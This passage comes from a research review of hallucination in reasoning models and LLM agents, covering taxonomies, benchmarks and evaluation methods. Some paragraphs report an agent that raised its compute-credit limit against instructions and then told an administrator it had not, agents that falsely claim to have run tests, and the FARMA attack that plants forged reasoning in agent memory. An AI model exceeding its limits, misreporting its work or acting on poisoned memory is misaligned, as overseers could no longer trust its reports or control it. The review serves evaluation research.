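Their results measure accuracy rather than hallucination, so abstentions and replies that never reach an answer count the same as false answers. Yao and colleagues report that models trained only by reinforcement learning tend to get stuck in repetition, which may explain part of the largest drop, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. The companies that built the models also used different data and rewards, so the training method was not the only difference between the groups.

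*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested 12 models and found significantly more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. The researchers checked errors on HaluEval questions by hand and found that the most common source was a mistaken intermediate step, though some wrong answers followed correct reasoning.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) examined tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that is not available. The rate rose after reinforcement learning, even when the training tasks involved no tools, and it was higher in a distilled model. It also rose when the researchers turned on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models, an especially useful comparison because the model's weights stay the same. But Yao and colleagues found that turning on this mode raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 61.1% to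 65.1%. Reasoning may therefore help a model recall facts while making it more likely to hallucinate tools.

Surveys of reasoning models interpret the evidence differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can hallucinate more on simple tasks that need little reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that these models hallucinate more in general, but says the effect of the full two-step recipe is disputed.

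Yu and colleagues set a stricter test of whether better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability that a particular intervention causes, and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability. The intervention has the harmful joint effect if:

Δ*R* > δ<sub>R</sub> and Δ*F* < −δ<sub>F</sub>

Researchers must choose the two δ values, which are the smallest changes they consider meaningful, before the test. They must also keep everything else the same, including the starting model and the test questions. None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues checked established such an effect. Most of the studies were not designed to test for it, so Yu and colleagues rightly say that the question remains open.

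The test also doesn't cover everything a developer needs to know. A training method that damaged factual accuracy without improving reasoning would not meet the test, but a developer would still want to avoid it.

### Answer length and abstention

A model that writes longer answers has more opportunities to be wrong. If 5% of its claims are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of answers with 10 claims and 87% of answers with 40 claims will contain at least one false claim. Yu and colleagues therefore do not treat the long-answer results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as evidence about reasoning alone, because the models compared also differed in how much detail they gave. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem with a training reward that balances factual precision with detail and relevance.

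Abstention also complicates comparisons between different amounts of reasoning time. In one study that Yu and colleagues review, neither accuracy nor hallucination changed steadily as models received more computation, partly because how often they chose to answer also changed. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting both coverage (the share of requests answered) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). On PersonQA, o3 had higher coverage and higher risk than o1.

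Heavy use of reasoning does not fix the amount of guessing, since recent models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience still differ widely.

### Errors that the old types miss

A model can reach a true answer through a false step. Suppose it reasons that Australia's capital is wherever the first federal parliament met in 1901, and that this was Canberra. The parliament met in Melbourne, but Canberra is the correct answer. An annotator who read the reasoning could label the step a factual error under Huang and colleagues' scheme, while a benchmark that checks only the answer would score the response as correct.

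The hallucination types from earlier surveys can fit badly even when the reasoning is visible. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, gets the other three remainders wrong, and arrives at 27 instead of 3. The answer agrees with the steps, so "logical inconsistency", which requires a contradiction, does not clearly apply.

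Written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model copies an answer that the user suggested, then writes a sound derivation of it. Every line may be true and consistent with the prompt, so none of the old types of hallucination applies. Yu and colleagues call the missing property "process faithfulness", which gives "faithfulness" yet another meaning. To test for it, researchers have to change a premise or step and see whether the answer changes, because reading the text is not enough. They cannot do this if the provider hides the reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* lists this failure separately from hallucination, which seems sensible because the text may contain nothing false about its subject.

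An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can report actions it never took, such as running tests on a program. Evaluators can check such a claim against a log of the agent's actions, but not against an encyclopedia. They can also use the log to catch an agent that hides what it did. OpenAI's system card describes such a case from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The agent was told not to change its limit of 100 computing credits. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

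Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue a goal, so this looks more like deception than hallucination. Yu and colleagues use "deception" only when there is evidence of concealment in pursuit of a goal. By that standard, a false report of having run tests does not by itself show deception.

### How newer surveys extend the types

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by where in an agent's work the error occurs rather than by what the output conflicts with.

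| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent misunderstands the goal, divides it badly or makes a flawed plan |
| Execution | It chooses an invented or irrelevant tool, or gives a tool the wrong inputs |
| Perception | It misrepresents its surroundings |
| Memorization | It retrieves the wrong memory or updates its memory incorrectly |
| Communication | It exchanges false or misleading information with other agents |

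Lin and colleagues define execution hallucination as an agent claiming to have completed steps it did not perform. But the two subtypes they list cover only the choice of tool and the tool's inputs. An agent that reports success without calling any tool fits the definition but neither subtype.

The scheme also uses "hallucination" very broadly. Lin and colleagues say agent hallucinations often arise within the agent's own processes, yet they list among the causes poor tool documentation and a distorted camera lens, which most engineers would call a hardware fault. They also keep the older types, factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, within the new ones by naming them as a cause of bad messages between agents.

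Yu and colleagues keep the older labels and add a record of five separate checks, called UIPCA:

- U: does the reasoning use an unsupported premise?
- I: does it make an invalid inference?
- P: do later steps depend on a confirmed error?
- C: does the answer contradict the visible reasoning?
- A: did the system break a rule set in advance, such as a requirement to verify a number before releasing it?

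The result of each check can also be "unknown", for example when a provider hides the reasoning. In the remainder problem, I and P apply but C does not, so correcting only the final number would leave the faulty steps in place. A made-up claim to have run tests could count under U if the action log is the agreed evidence.

Two members of a research laboratory applied the scheme independently to 48 cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 for U, 0.73 for I and 0.86 for P. They agreed perfectly on C, though only four cases had such a contradiction. They could not test A because none of the cases came with a rule. The results suggest that people can apply most of the scheme, but they don't show that it leads to better repairs, which Yu and colleagues list as an open question.

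Both surveys discuss errors that spread from one step or agent to the next. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested this by passing answers between GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so errors did not simply accumulate. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed or softened some true claims along with the false ones. The hallucination score is imperfect because it partly measures how similar a claim is to a reference fact, and a sentence with one wrong date can be very similar to the correct version.

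Memory can make an error last beyond a single conversation. Yu and colleagues describe an attack called FARMA, which stores forged reasoning in an agent's memory so that the agent uses it later. Safeguards can also block corrections. In one shared-memory service, a filter against near-duplicates could reject a corrected entry before it was checked for contradictions.

### What lasted and what dated

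Later surveys still use the early surveys' vocabulary. According to Alansari and Luqman, Saxena and Bhattacharyya sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic types in a more recent survey of detection. Cossio also treats this distinction as central, and Jamshidi and colleagues apply it to multi-agent systems. Yu and colleagues keep factuality and source faithfulness as separate checks. The definitions have been less stable, since Jamshidi and colleagues define "extrinsic" by a lack of external evidence rather than by its relation to the supplied source. Lamba and colleagues also keep the three-stage account of causes, though "training" now has to include methods that the 2023 surveys did not describe.

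The earlier surveys' account of knowledge limits has held up best. OpenAI used it to explain o4-mini's results, and Lin and colleagues apply it to agents that plan confidently beyond the limits of their knowledge. It also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning mainly recovers facts a model has already stored.

Advice about particular methods became outdated faster. The value of chain of thought, for example, turned out to depend on the model's training and on whether the task requires facts or tools. Model rankings have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues point out that Vectara has changed the documents and scoring in its summarization test, so its successive results do not form a single ranking.

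The benchmark lists are out of date too. Huang and colleagues and both Wang surveys listed TruthfulQA, FreshQA and HaluEval, but Yu and colleagues' main benchmark table includes none of them. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* still used HaluEval questions in 2025, however. Yu and colleagues' table adds tests of reasoning steps, abstention and long-term memory, but they found few shared benchmarks that test whether a system asks for clarification, refers a case to an expert or reverses a harmful change to its memory.
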